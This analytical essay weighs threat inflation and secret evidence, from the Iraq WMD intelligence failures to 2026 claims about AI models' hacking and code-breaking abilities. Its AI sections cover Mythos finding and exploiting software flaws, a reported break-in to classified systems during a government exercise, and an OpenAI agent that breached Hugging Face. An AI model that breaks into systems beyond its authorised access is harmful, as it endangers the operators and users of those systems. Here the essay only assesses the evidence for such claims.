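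Readers could also notice whether experts gave reasons that others could check. Albright's institute published its study of the tubes on its website. Warrick recalled that when he asked CIA officials for their side, they answered, "we know what we're talking about but we can't tell you". They may have had good reasons for secrecy, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the secret argument was strong or weak. The specialists who were able to judge were telling Warrick that the tubes were unsuitable.

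## Did officials inflate the threat, or did they believe it?

After the invasion, the administration blamed faulty intelligence for its claims about Iraqi weapons. Kaufmann rejected this defence and attributed the errors to top officials. He wrote that they had already settled on a policy and chose assessments for their political usefulness. He quoted Paul Wolfowitz, by then deputy defense secretary, who said in May 2003 that officials had "settled on the one issue that everyone could agree on". An unnamed official told ABC News, "We were not lying," and called it "just a matter of emphasis".

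Neither remark shows what the officials believed. People with several reasons for a policy often stress the most persuasive one, and they may believe all of them. Where the errors arose still matters, because better analysts would not stop a government from misusing good intelligence.

### What the first inquiries found

In July 2004 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the agencies had overstated most of the major judgements in the October 2002 estimate or lacked the evidence for them. It considered the judgement on ballistic missiles reasonable. The committee blamed "group think", the psychologist Irving Janis's term for group members adjusting their opinions to the perceived consensus.

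The agencies told their officers abroad to find out where Iraq kept its weapons, not whether it had any. Analysts assumed that informants who denied the weapons were lying or ignorant, and valued those who reported them. When Iraq bought equipment through front companies, analysts took the secrecy as a sign of a weapons programme. But Iraq bought ordinary goods the same way, partly because UN procedures were slow and partly because secret deals helped Iraqi officials take a cut. Nobody assigned a "red team" to argue that Iraq had no active programmes. A senior official involved in the estimate said outside reviewers would only have been an "amen chorus" that agreed with it.

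In its covering letter to President Bush, the WMD Commission (2005) said the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgements about Iraqi weapons but had told him what they believed. It blamed analysts for letting their suspicion of Iraq grow until they required proof that Iraq had no weapons, and for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had, but it did not blame them for the suspicion itself.

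These findings contradict Kaufmann on the aluminium tubes and the germ trucks, because CIA analysts were misjudging both in 2001, well before the White House began its campaign for war.

Neither inquiry cleared the officials, however, because neither examined how they had used the intelligence. The Senate committee left that question for a second phase, and Bush's order creating the commission did not authorise it to investigate the matter. Laurence Silberman, a co-chairman of the commission, suggested when reporters pressed him that a stream of exaggerated information had misled the president, according to The Vindicator's *Intelligence Report*. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Vice President Cheney was already saying that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons before the agencies had finished their estimate, as the Arms Control Association points out.

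### Comparing the speeches with the intelligence

The second phase lasted until June 2008. For the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008), staff compared five major speeches by Bush, Cheney and Secretary of State Powell, along with other statements, with hundreds of intelligence documents from before the war. The main verdicts were:

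| What officials said | Whether the intelligence supported it |
|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme | Generally, but officials did not mention substantial disagreements among the agencies |
| Iraq had biological weapons and mobile laboratories | Yes |
| Iraq had chemical weapons | Yes, but before the October estimate officials left out doubts about whether it was still making them |
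| Iraq had drones that could deliver such weapons | Generally, but officials sounded more certain than the agencies |
| Iraq had weapons facilities too deep underground for ordinary bombs | No |
| Iraq had contacts with al-Qaeda | Yes |
| Iraq was al-Qaeda's partner or had trained it to use weapons | No |
| Saddam was prepared to give terrorists WMD to attack the United States | No, the intelligence contradicted it |
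| Political, security and economic prospects after the invasion | Officials' statements did not reflect the agencies' concerns |

Supporters of the war used the same report to defend Bush. In a *Washington Post* column, *Report complicates 'Bush Lied' mantra*, Hiatt noted that the report had judged nearly all of the weapons claims "substantiated" or "generally substantiated". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, replied that Hiatt had quoted the favourable half of the verdict on nuclear weapons and left out the half about disagreements. Both quotations were accurate. The committee had asked only whether intelligence supported a statement, so a claim that repeated a bad estimate still counted as substantiated.

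The committee approved the report by 10 votes to 5. Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* reports that some Republicans complained that the majority had refused to examine statements by the Clinton administration and had given the officials no chance to respond. They also collected prewar statements by Democrats. Senator Rockefeller, the chairman, had said in October 2002 that Iraq posed "an imminent threat". He answered that members of Congress saw less intelligence than the president and were not the ones pushing for an invasion. That is fair, but his statement also shows that people outside the administration sincerely believed the claims.

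The committee did not say why officials had gone beyond the intelligence, but its findings leave the agencies only partly to blame. The agencies misled the White House about the weapons, but they had not told it that Saddam was al-Qaeda's partner or was ready to arm terrorists. Kaufmann's account of the errors fits the claims about terrorism much better than the claims about weapons.

### Whether officials pressed the analysts

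Kaufmann also argued that officials had coerced analysts into providing useful conclusions. The 2004 and 2005 inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgement about weapons. Senators disagreed about this when they presented the 2004 report. Rockefeller said the report failed to explain an "environment of intense pressure", and the Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, replied that he saw no evidence of undue pressure on any analyst, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*.

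The dispute over whether the intelligence was politicised was partly about what the word means. The WMD Commission counted pressure as politicisation only if it skewed an analyst's judgement. The CIA's ombudsman, who handles complaints about politicisation, thought analysts on Iraq had worked under more pressure than any others in the agency's history, but he meant the volume of work and the deadlines. All the Iraq weapons analysts whom the commission interviewed said they had reached their conclusions independently. This did not surprise Paul Pillar, who had been the national intelligence officer for the Middle East. *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (Prados, 2008) quotes him as saying that any analyst would be reluctant to admit to having written a politicised paper, and that successful politicisation is almost always subtle.

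Pillar was right that the denials prove little, since analysts would probably have given them either way. But most of Kaufmann's evidence of coercion is hard to check because it came from officials who complained anonymously to reporters. The most revealing testimony is in the commission's own report, where a representative of the Energy Department denied that political pressure lay behind its agreement that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, but added that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say the opposite. The approaching war could influence what the department was willing to say without anyone threatening it.

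Some CIA weapons analysts also said managers rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus. In an April 2004 survey, 17 percent of staff at the agency's weapons centre said some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23 percent of all CIA analysts. The centre was apparently no worse than the rest of the agency, at least by then.

The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) argued that the commission had contradicted itself by reporting the removal of two analysts who wanted the CIA to admit its mistakes. But the analysts were removed after the invasion, so their removal is better evidence of the CIA protecting its reputation than of White House pressure before the war.

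The pressure is easier to document in the case of al-Qaeda. In June 2002 the CIA circulated a paper on Iraq's ties to the group. The agency's head of analysis had asked the authors to "lean far forward" and stretch the evidence as far as it would go, and the paper called its approach "purposefully aggressive". The CIA's Middle East analysts wanted stronger evidence and had not agreed to the paper. Four days after it circulated, someone complained to the ombudsman that readers could not tell that these analysts had not agreed to it.

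Even this paper was too cautious for some people at the Pentagon. An intelligence analyst working for Douglas Feith, the under secretary for policy, wrote that the CIA's interpretation of its evidence "ought to be ignored". In August, Feith's staff briefed Defense Secretary Rumsfeld with slides that listed the Prague meeting as a known contact and criticised the agencies for demanding "juridical evidence". They left out the slide with this criticism when they briefed Tenet, the CIA's director, on 15 August. Tenet later said he "didn't think much of" the briefing, but he delayed the CIA's next paper so that analysts could discuss it with Feith's staff. That month, according to Kaufmann, Wolfowitz also pressed two FBI agents to admit that they could not prove Mohamed Atta had *not* been in Prague.

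The agencies did not accept the alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda that Feith's staff described, and in 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general called the office's work inappropriate, though not illegal. So the analysts resisted on the subject where pressure is best documented. They made serious errors about weapons, but there is less evidence that anyone pressured them into making them.

### A reasonable guess or a politicised one

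The political scientist Robert Jervis used this contrast to argue that politicisation did not cause the main errors about weapons. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he wrote that the agencies had made a reasonable inference but held it with too much certainty. Saddam had used chemical weapons, hidden a biological programme, and accepted years of sanctions when full cooperation might have ended them. The most obvious explanation was that he still had something to hide. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the agencies less confident but probably would not have reversed their conclusion.

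Governments that opposed the war had similar suspicions. In February 2003 the French president, Jacques Chirac, spoke of Iraq's "probable possession" of WMD, and Germany's intelligence service had supplied Curveball's reports. Their suspicions are good evidence that Washington did not invent the whole threat. But the services exchanged information, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Hans Blix later recalled Chirac telling him privately that intelligence services "intoxicate each other". The agreement was also not universal, as Vladimir Putin said in October 2002 that Russia had no trustworthy evidence of such weapons in Iraq.

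Joshua Rovner, another political scientist, argues in an essay for FPRI, a Philadelphia think tank, that before the summer of 2002 American and British analysts suspected Iraq of keeping a small stock of weapons but were open about how little they knew. From that summer their estimates became more alarming and more certain, without much new evidence. No earlier American estimate had put Iraq's chemical stockpile above 100 tonnes. The October estimate raised the upper limit to 500 tonnes, which according to Rovner reflected the size of the stockpile before the 1991 war.

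Rovner distinguishes direct politicisation, in which officials bully analysts, from indirect politicisation, in which they signal what they want to hear. Cheney visited CIA headquarters about a dozen times, and he and others kept asking about the same subjects. The WMD Commission considered such questions legitimate, even from officials looking for support for a policy, and wanted policymakers to ask more questions. Hard questions improve analysis if officials ask them about both welcome and unwelcome conclusions. But by Prados's account, Cheney pressed his briefers when other agencies gave a darker picture than the CIA.

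According to Rovner, politicisation also made the agencies slower to correct themselves, because changing a published conclusion would have meant publicly admitting error. This helps explain why neither country seriously reassessed its estimates when inspectors began reporting from Iraq. But groupthink could have had the same effect, and the agencies' language on biological weapons had been getting firmer since 2000, before Bush took office. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) judged that the shift in 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence, and that still seems right. Rovner is most convincing on why the estimates sounded so certain, and Jervis on why the agencies suspected Iraq at all.

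### Whether leaders lied

Other scholars think the main problem was deception. In *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), John Mearsheimer, who had opposed the war, argued that officials lied when they said they knew for certain that Iraq had WMD, when Rumsfeld claimed "bulletproof" evidence of ties to al-Qaeda, and when Bush, having already decided on war, said he still hoped for peace. The New York Times reported in 2004 that officials had worried privately that the nuclear case was weak while sounding certain in public. According to a British record of a Downing Street meeting in July 2002, the head of MI6, just back from Washington, said that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy".

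This is strong evidence that officials misrepresented how much they knew, but it does not show that they thought Iraq had no weapons. No known document shows that Bush or Cheney thought so. American troops entered Iraq with protective suits because their commanders expected chemical attacks. The same army left the Tuwaitha nuclear complex unguarded long enough for looters to get in, which seems inconsistent with the government's stated fear of terrorists obtaining nuclear material. But the whole occupation was so badly planned that this may be weak evidence of what officials believed.

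### Whether uncertainty was enough to cause the war

Other scholars think officials could have gone to war without being sure that the weapons existed. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that a state may rationally attack a rival that is not arming, if it cannot see what the rival is doing and would lose a great deal of power by waiting. In an invented example, peace with an unarmed Iraq is worth 90 to the United States, peace with a nuclear-armed Iraq is worth 50, and a quick victory is worth 80. If q is the probability that Iraq is secretly arming, peace is worth 90 − 40q on average, so war is the better choice whenever q is above one in four. Saddam could promise not to arm, but the United States could not hold him to it.

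If the government expects a harder war, worth only 60, q has to exceed three in four. A government reasoning this way should have cared a great deal about the cost of an occupation, and should have lowered q when inspectors found no nuclear programme. The administration appeared to do neither. The political scientist David Lake gave such theories only "two cheers" because he thought both governments held on to false beliefs when better information was available. *Bargaining Theory and Rationalist Explanations for the Iraq War* (McKoy and Lake, 2011) continued the argument.

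The historian Melvyn Leffler also takes the officials' fear seriously in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023). He interviewed many of them and concluded that Bush made the decisions himself and was not controlled by Cheney or the neoconservatives. In his account, Bush was afraid of another attack, confident in American power and far too optimistic about what it could achieve. Leffler says Bush hoped the threat of force would make Saddam disarm or leave, and did not decide on war until early 2003.

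Critics replied that Leffler relied too much on the memories of people with reputations to protect. Some evidence also conflicts with his account of when the president decided on war. In July 2002, the head of MI6 reported that Washington now regarded military action as inevitable. Richard Haass, the State Department's head of policy planning, recalled Condoleezza Rice telling him that month that the president had made up his mind.

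The historian Joseph Stieb, reviewing the debate in 2023, divided scholars into those who think the administration was seeking security and those who think it wanted to preserve American dominance. Ahsan Butt, who is in the second group, argues that after September 11 the administration wanted to defeat an enemy to show the world its strength, and that Iraq was a convenient one. This would explain why officials lost so little confidence when the evidence did not support their claims. But a government can want to demonstrate its power and also be frightened, and the documents released so far do not show which motive was stronger.

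### The British dossier

Britain is the obvious choice among the comparisons Kaufmann called for, because its government made nearly the same claims in a different political system. On 24 September 2002 it published a dossier on Iraqi weapons in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which writes Britain's main intelligence assessments. Tony Blair, the prime minister, told Parliament that the intelligence behind it was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

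Blair's staff knew there were gaps in the evidence. One of them, Daniel Pruce, suggested issuing the dossier in the committee's name because that "makes it more interesting to the media". He also wanted the dossier to advertise that its unsupported assertions came from intelligence. Kaufmann thought the authority of the American presidency gave the same advantage.

The most famous claim in the dossier was that Iraq could have some of its chemical and biological weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them. *The Sun* reported it under the headline "Brits 45 mins from doom". The intelligence concerned short-range battlefield weapons, but the dossier did not say so. MI6 had received the intelligence through a chain of sources and later came to doubt it.

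Lord Butler's inquiry concluded in July 2004 that the dossier should not have included the 45-minute claim without explaining which weapons it referred to. It found that the dossier went to the outer limits of the available intelligence but not beyond them, and saw no evidence of deliberate distortion. Cirincione and Alexis (2004), in *A Job Half Done*, called Butler's report and the US Senate's "devastating critiques" of British and American intelligence.

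Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, also found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier. But Blair had written in the foreword that he believed the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot concluded that the intelligence had not established this, and that the JIC should have told Blair so. He also found that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options.

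As in Washington, some specialists had objected. Brian Jones, the chief WMD expert on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, tried to get the stronger claims toned down. A Federation of American Scientists review of his memoir says others consistently deflected his efforts.

Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, resigned from the cabinet on 17 March 2003 and told Parliament that Iraq probably had no WMD "in the commonly understood sense of the term". The next day, 139 Labour members voted for an amendment opposing their own government's policy. The House of Commons still approved the war by 412 votes to 149, because most of the Conservative opposition supported it.

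Britain therefore had the open, well-informed dissent that was scarce in Washington, and still went to war. But the British case is not an independent test, because the two governments shared intelligence and drafted their public papers at about the same time, and by March British troops were already waiting in Kuwait.

### Whether a better debate would have stopped the war

Kaufmann thought the war probably could not have happened without the failure of debate. Roberts, an ally of the administration, conceded in 2004 that Congress might not have authorised force if it had received accurate intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. Forty-one senators can normally block a vote, so the 23 who voted against authorising force would have needed 18 more to block it.

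A better debate would not have given Congress accurate intelligence. In the autumn of 2002 nobody could have shown that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons, so those suspicions would have remained. But a good debate would have weakened the nuclear claim and removed much of the case that Iraq was allied with al-Qaeda. Some senators would probably have changed their votes, but others wanted Saddam gone for reasons that did not depend on either claim. White House lawyers had also advised Bush that he could attack without a new vote. The political scientist Frank Harvey has argued that Al Gore, had he won the 2000 election, would probably have ended up in the same war.

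With a better debate, Congress seems more likely to have delayed authorising war than to have refused. Senator Levin proposed authorising force only if the UN approved it first, and lost by 75 votes to 24. Something like his proposal might have passed, and Congress could then have voted on war after hearing from the inspectors. Even that might not have stopped an administration determined to invade, but its officials would have had to argue against much better evidence.

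### What the reforms changed

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004. It created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the agencies, a role that had previously belonged to the head of the CIA. It also required checks on whether analysts described the reliability of their sources, expressed their uncertainty and separated evidence from assumptions. A 2007 directive turned these requirements into written standards. A 2015 revision assigned fixed ranges to terms of probability such as "likely", which means a 55 to 80 percent chance. Analysts must also keep the probability of an event separate from their confidence in the judgement, which depends on the quality of the evidence.

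Some practices improved before the standards existed. The WMD Commission reported that by March 2005, officials producing national estimates were asking intelligence collection agencies to evaluate their sources, and that recent estimates described gaps and disagreements more openly.

The 2007 estimate on Iran shows the change. Its public summary began by explaining its terms. The agencies had "high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, but only "moderate confidence" that it had not restarted. The summary also named the Energy Department as less sure than others that the entire programme had stopped, a kind of detail that the public paper on Iraq had left out. The agencies had reversed their view of two years earlier. Even so, Rovner notes, the controversy over the Iranian estimates convinced some observers that the agencies were trying to constrain policy.

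The standards have not ended complaints about politicisation. In 2015 analysts at the US military's Central Command said that their superiors had changed assessments to exaggerate the success of air strikes against the Islamic State, according to Outside the Beltway's *Are The Intelligence Reports On ISIS Being Cooked, And If So Why?*. These analysts were complaining of threat deflation. The Pentagon's inspector general later found no proof of falsification. The standards also bind only the agencies, so a president can still declassify the convenient parts of an estimate and leave out the dissents.

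The memory of Iraq may have changed politics more than the new rules did. In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, the British government published a letter in which the JIC's chairman called it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. He admitted that the committee was less sure of the motive. The House of Commons rejected military action by 285 votes to 272, and several members cited the 2002 dossier. Unlike Iraq in 2002, Syria did have chemical weapons, and UN inspectors confirmed within weeks that the victims had died from sarin.

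## Secret evidence about AI hacking and code-breaking in 2026

The rules Congress wrote after Iraq apply to intelligence agencies, but by 2026 private companies also held secret evidence about threats to national security. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American AI developers, test their models before releasing them. That year the companies, a senior senator and several government agencies warned that such models could break into computers or weaken encryption. Outsiders could check some of these warnings fairly well, but they could hardly check others.

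### Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and said it was too good at hacking for a public release. The company gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. This effort, Project Glasswing, was worth more than $100 million.

To break into a computer through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, a program that uses it to do something the owner does not want. Many flaws never lead to a usable exploit. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Mythos had by itself found flaws in every major operating system and web browser that the makers did not know about, and had written exploits for them. Anthropic published hundreds of pages on the model. But publishing a flaw before the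 software's maker has repaired it helps attackers, so readers had to take part of the evidence on trust.

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" because outsiders could not evaluate the model. The sceptic accepted some of the results but wanted to know under what conditions Mythos had found the flaws and how much people had helped, questions that only Anthropic and its partners could answer in April.

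Britain's government-run AI Security Institute (AISI) soon ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, with significant improvement on multi-stage simulated attacks. But the test networks were vulnerable, and Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, pointed out that the institute could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

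In June the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of all the public evidence it could find. Epoch concluded that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits, and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but that its practical advantage at finding flaws was unclear. Reports of new flaws had risen sharply under Project Glasswing, but so had spending on the search. If ten times as much spending yields eight times as many flaws, the new model may be no better at finding them than the old one.

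Sceptics also argued that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. The benchmark results are a fair challenge. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin replied that such benchmarks leave out some of what matters. But he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated Mythos's abilities, and he had made an alarming video about the model himself.

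The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence. It counts against the danger only if a dangerous model would have caused a disaster within weeks, and criminals may need longer than that. If Glasswing's partners repaired the worst flaws in time, a summer without a disaster would also be a sign of success. A company could use that argument to make its warning unfalsifiable, because either outcome would seem to confirm it. Anthropic's claim did not depend on that argument, because AISI could have found that Mythos was no better than older models.

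### Senator Warner and the classified systems

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and helps protect its most secret networks, was among the organisations with access to Mythos. At a hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, the vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, relayed an account he had heard from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the agency. Warner said Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks.

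*The Economist* quoted Warner accurately. Social media users then spread the quotation over the weekend without its context, according to SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. A popular screenshot was captioned "BREAKING: NSA confirms", although no agency had publicly confirmed anything. The Security Affairs headline *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* attributed the systems to the NSA, but Warner had said "our", which could equally mean the whole government's.

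The break-in was also part of an exercise that the agency ran with people from Anthropic. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reports a partial correction from an unnamed American official, who told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities within hours. Finding vulnerabilities is only the first of the two steps in an attack. If the testers started with inside access, the flaws would still be worrying, but they would not show that an attacker could break in from outside. To judge the exercise, an outsider would need to know what access the testers gave the model, how much they helped it and whether anyone was trying to stop it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that nobody had disclosed even which systems were involved.

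Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of the most capable models before release. In the longer quotation on the blog Virtual Uncle, he thanked God that the developer was Anthropic and warned against relying on voluntary tests by a "less ethical CEO". His argument holds even if only the milder version of the story is true. If a model can find serious flaws in secret networks within hours, the government has good reason to want to know before the public can use it.

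Warner had heard the claim from Rudd, the official in the best position to know. But people who read the screenshot were at least four steps from the exercise, and a qualification could have disappeared at any step. Every repetition of the sentence relied on a single account, as with Curveball's reports. The unnamed official is not a strong source either, so it remains unclear whether Rudd overstated the result, Warner misunderstood it, or the unnamed official played it down.

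Classified briefings make it hard for members of Congress to debate a threat in public. In 2002 Bob Graham had read the doubts about Iraq but was not allowed to repeat them. Warner could repeat an alarming conclusion, but he didn't describe the test behind it, so listeners had no way to judge it. Colleagues who wanted to challenge him would have needed the same briefing from the same agency.

At about the same time, the Trump administration blocked foreign access to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two leading models, without warning allied governments. This does not necessarily confirm the account Warner had heard, because officials who had heard the same account might have acted on it whether or not it was exact.

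In July an OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out computer tasks by itself, breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The breach shows that AI can get into a working company's systems, not just test networks. It does not confirm Warner's claim, because the model came from a different developer and Hugging Face is not a classified network. One success also does not show how often such attempts fail or whether AI can break encryption.

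### Two announcements about encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to create but, as far as anyone knew, far too hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so governments were already planning to move to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different problems. Many of these involve lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

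On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattices from an unreleased model, including a theoretical attack that bears on two of the new standards. Two days later the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting encryption already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that day that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research.

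*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and that these weaknesses had nothing to do with the lattice papers.

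| | Lattice results | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption affected | Two post-quantum standards, in theory | Some systems now in use; officials have not named them |
| What outsiders can examine | The papers and computer-checked proofs | Nothing |
| Who has judged them in public | An outside panel, the US standards agency and the NCSC | The companies, three US agencies and the NCSC |
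| Practical danger | None at present | No "immediate and widespread threat" |
| What would show the claim false | A mistake in the published work | Nothing that outsiders can see |

The lattice results were checked in two ways. A computer program verified the proofs line by line, which establishes that the theorems are true but not whether they matter in practice. To assess that, Anthropic had sent the results on 16 November to cryptographers who formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), released on the day of publication, the attack would take vastly more computation than older attacks that were already impractical. Even 2^1000 operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

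CIRG expected somebody to improve the attack soon, and recommended encryption systems that users could replace quickly. It also said that some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for a different family of lattice systems. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reported that Britain's NCSC held a similar view. Anthropic itself had said that the results had no practical consequences for today's security.

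### What the public knows about the undisclosed weaknesses

In a press release of 2 December, the NSA described "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quoted it and was surprised by the urgency, because the replacement algorithms are all relatively new. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and the other two agencies denied any immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them years later. A weakness that nobody can yet exploit therefore already matters for secrets that have to last. The agencies deserve credit for publishing the reassuring part themselves, since the CIA mostly left such reassurance out of its public paper on Iraq.

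Users most wanted to know which companies and algorithms were involved, but the NSA had named neither, as Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. In its guidance, the NSA told operators of secret systems to remove several common encryption methods, but it did not say that anyone had broken them. Those methods already lack government approval for such systems.

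*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several guesses about the missing details. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption on the web were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the guidance that the discovery might concern one of the two, elliptic curves, and that an attack might not need a quantum computer. Schneier added to his post that a reliable source had told him one common elliptic curve was "broken". He warned that cryptographers, unlike most people, may call a system broken when an attack takes less computation than it should, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcement.

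Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, records that Prince first wrote "do not ignore this" and then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, lost much of its value. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that after a week of conflicting warnings, officials and the companies coordinated their statements to calm people.

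The companies probably did find real weaknesses, since two competitors reported them separately, although they did not say whether they had found the same ones. The lattice work shows that unreleased models can do original research in this field. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. According to unnamed sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused AI research on code-breaking at the NSA's request. Such disruptive steps show that people believe a claim, but the belief can still be wrong, as it was when American troops carried protective suits into Iraq to guard against chemical weapons.

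The NCSC's support adds less than it seems to. Whitehouse called the discovery "new" and "valid", but the NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, and he referred questions about its origin back to the NSA. His statement is strong evidence if British experts checked the mathematics themselves, but it adds nothing to the American assessment if they relied on it. NIST's expression of confidence does not resolve this, because it apparently concerned only the published lattice work.

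The severity of the weaknesses is much less certain. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei named no sources and was less sure than Reuters that all three companies had paused their work. "Enough computing power" could mean a month's use of a large data centre, or more computing power than any company will ever own.

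The decision to move to post-quantum encryption does not depend much on the answer. The government already wanted everyone to adopt it, and CIRG recommended continuing the move for reasons unrelated to the secret discoveries. The undisclosed evidence is needed only to justify moving faster. A false alarm would still do some harm, since Soghoian expects a rushed change to cost more than a planned one and to take important systems down.

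Secret evidence has to justify much more if the government uses it to restrict research. Reuters reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work on cryptography, and a right to see significant findings first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that such decisions should belong to the government. Such rules could keep dangerous methods from spreading, but they would also reduce the number of people who could contradict the NSA. The agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it has its own reasons for wanting to know about a weakness before others do.

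### The four signs

Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation give different results for the three claims:

| Sign | Mythos is unusually good at hacking | Mythos broke into almost all classified systems | AI found weaknesses in encryption now in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes beyond what disinterested experts find plausible | No for exploits, unclear for finding flaws | Probably, if it only found vulnerabilities | Unknown, but the basic claim is plausible |
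| Worst-case claims on unrelated questions | No | No | No |
| Double standards for evidence | Little sign of it | Yes, among people who spread it | Unknown |
| Circular logic | Among some supporters | No | Among some commentators |

The double standard over Warner's statement came mostly from its audience. People who shared the screenshot treated a second-hand sentence as official confirmation, and the correction got much less attention. This was no worse than ordinary carelessness, but it had the same effect as deliberately inflating the threat.

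People are tempted to reason in circles when the evidence is secret. Someone may argue that Mythos must be dangerous because Anthropic restricted it, and that Anthropic was right to restrict it because it is dangerous. The NSA's silence is weak evidence that the encryption problem is grave, though it can seem like proof. A company or agency would keep quiet about a grave problem, but it might also keep quiet about a modest one that it had not finished studying.

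For encryption, the signs of threat inflation that remain unknown are all ones that require access to the evidence. Outsiders can see that officials denied an immediate danger and did not make a string of worst-case claims, but not how the NSA weighed what the companies told it.

### Why finders keep a flaw secret

Secrecy about Iraqi weapons protected sources, but it sometimes also shielded weak arguments from scrutiny. There is a more direct reason to keep the details of a software flaw secret, since an attacker may need only a full description to exploit it.

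Suppose a million computers run a flawed program, and each month half of the owners who still lack the fix install it. If the person who found the flaw publishes the details on the day the fix is released, attackers can use them against all million computers. If the finder waits three months, only 125,000 are still exposed. The public loses little by the delay, since everyone can check the finding once the details are published.

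Encryption takes much longer to replace. The weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI reported are in the mathematics, so users have to switch to a different system. A presidential order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. The reason for secrecy could therefore last for years, during which outsiders would have to trust the people who made the claim. Secrecy cannot protect messages that a foreign government has already recorded.

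### What outsiders can still check

Outside experts could examine the evidence in confidence and publish a verdict. They could say whether a weakness is real, roughly what an attack would cost and whether they disagree among themselves, all without revealing the method. CIRG did something close to this for the lattice results during the two weeks before publication. Soghoian wants cryptographers briefed on the undisclosed weaknesses and allowed to talk about them. As he understands it, those who know about them have sworn secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke.

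The choice of reviewers matters as much as their clearances. In September 2002 the CIA showed its evidence on the aluminium tubes to outside contractors, who endorsed its theory in a day without hearing from the Energy Department. Reviewers of an agency's claim about AI should hear from people who doubt it, and be able to publish a dissent without the agency's permission.

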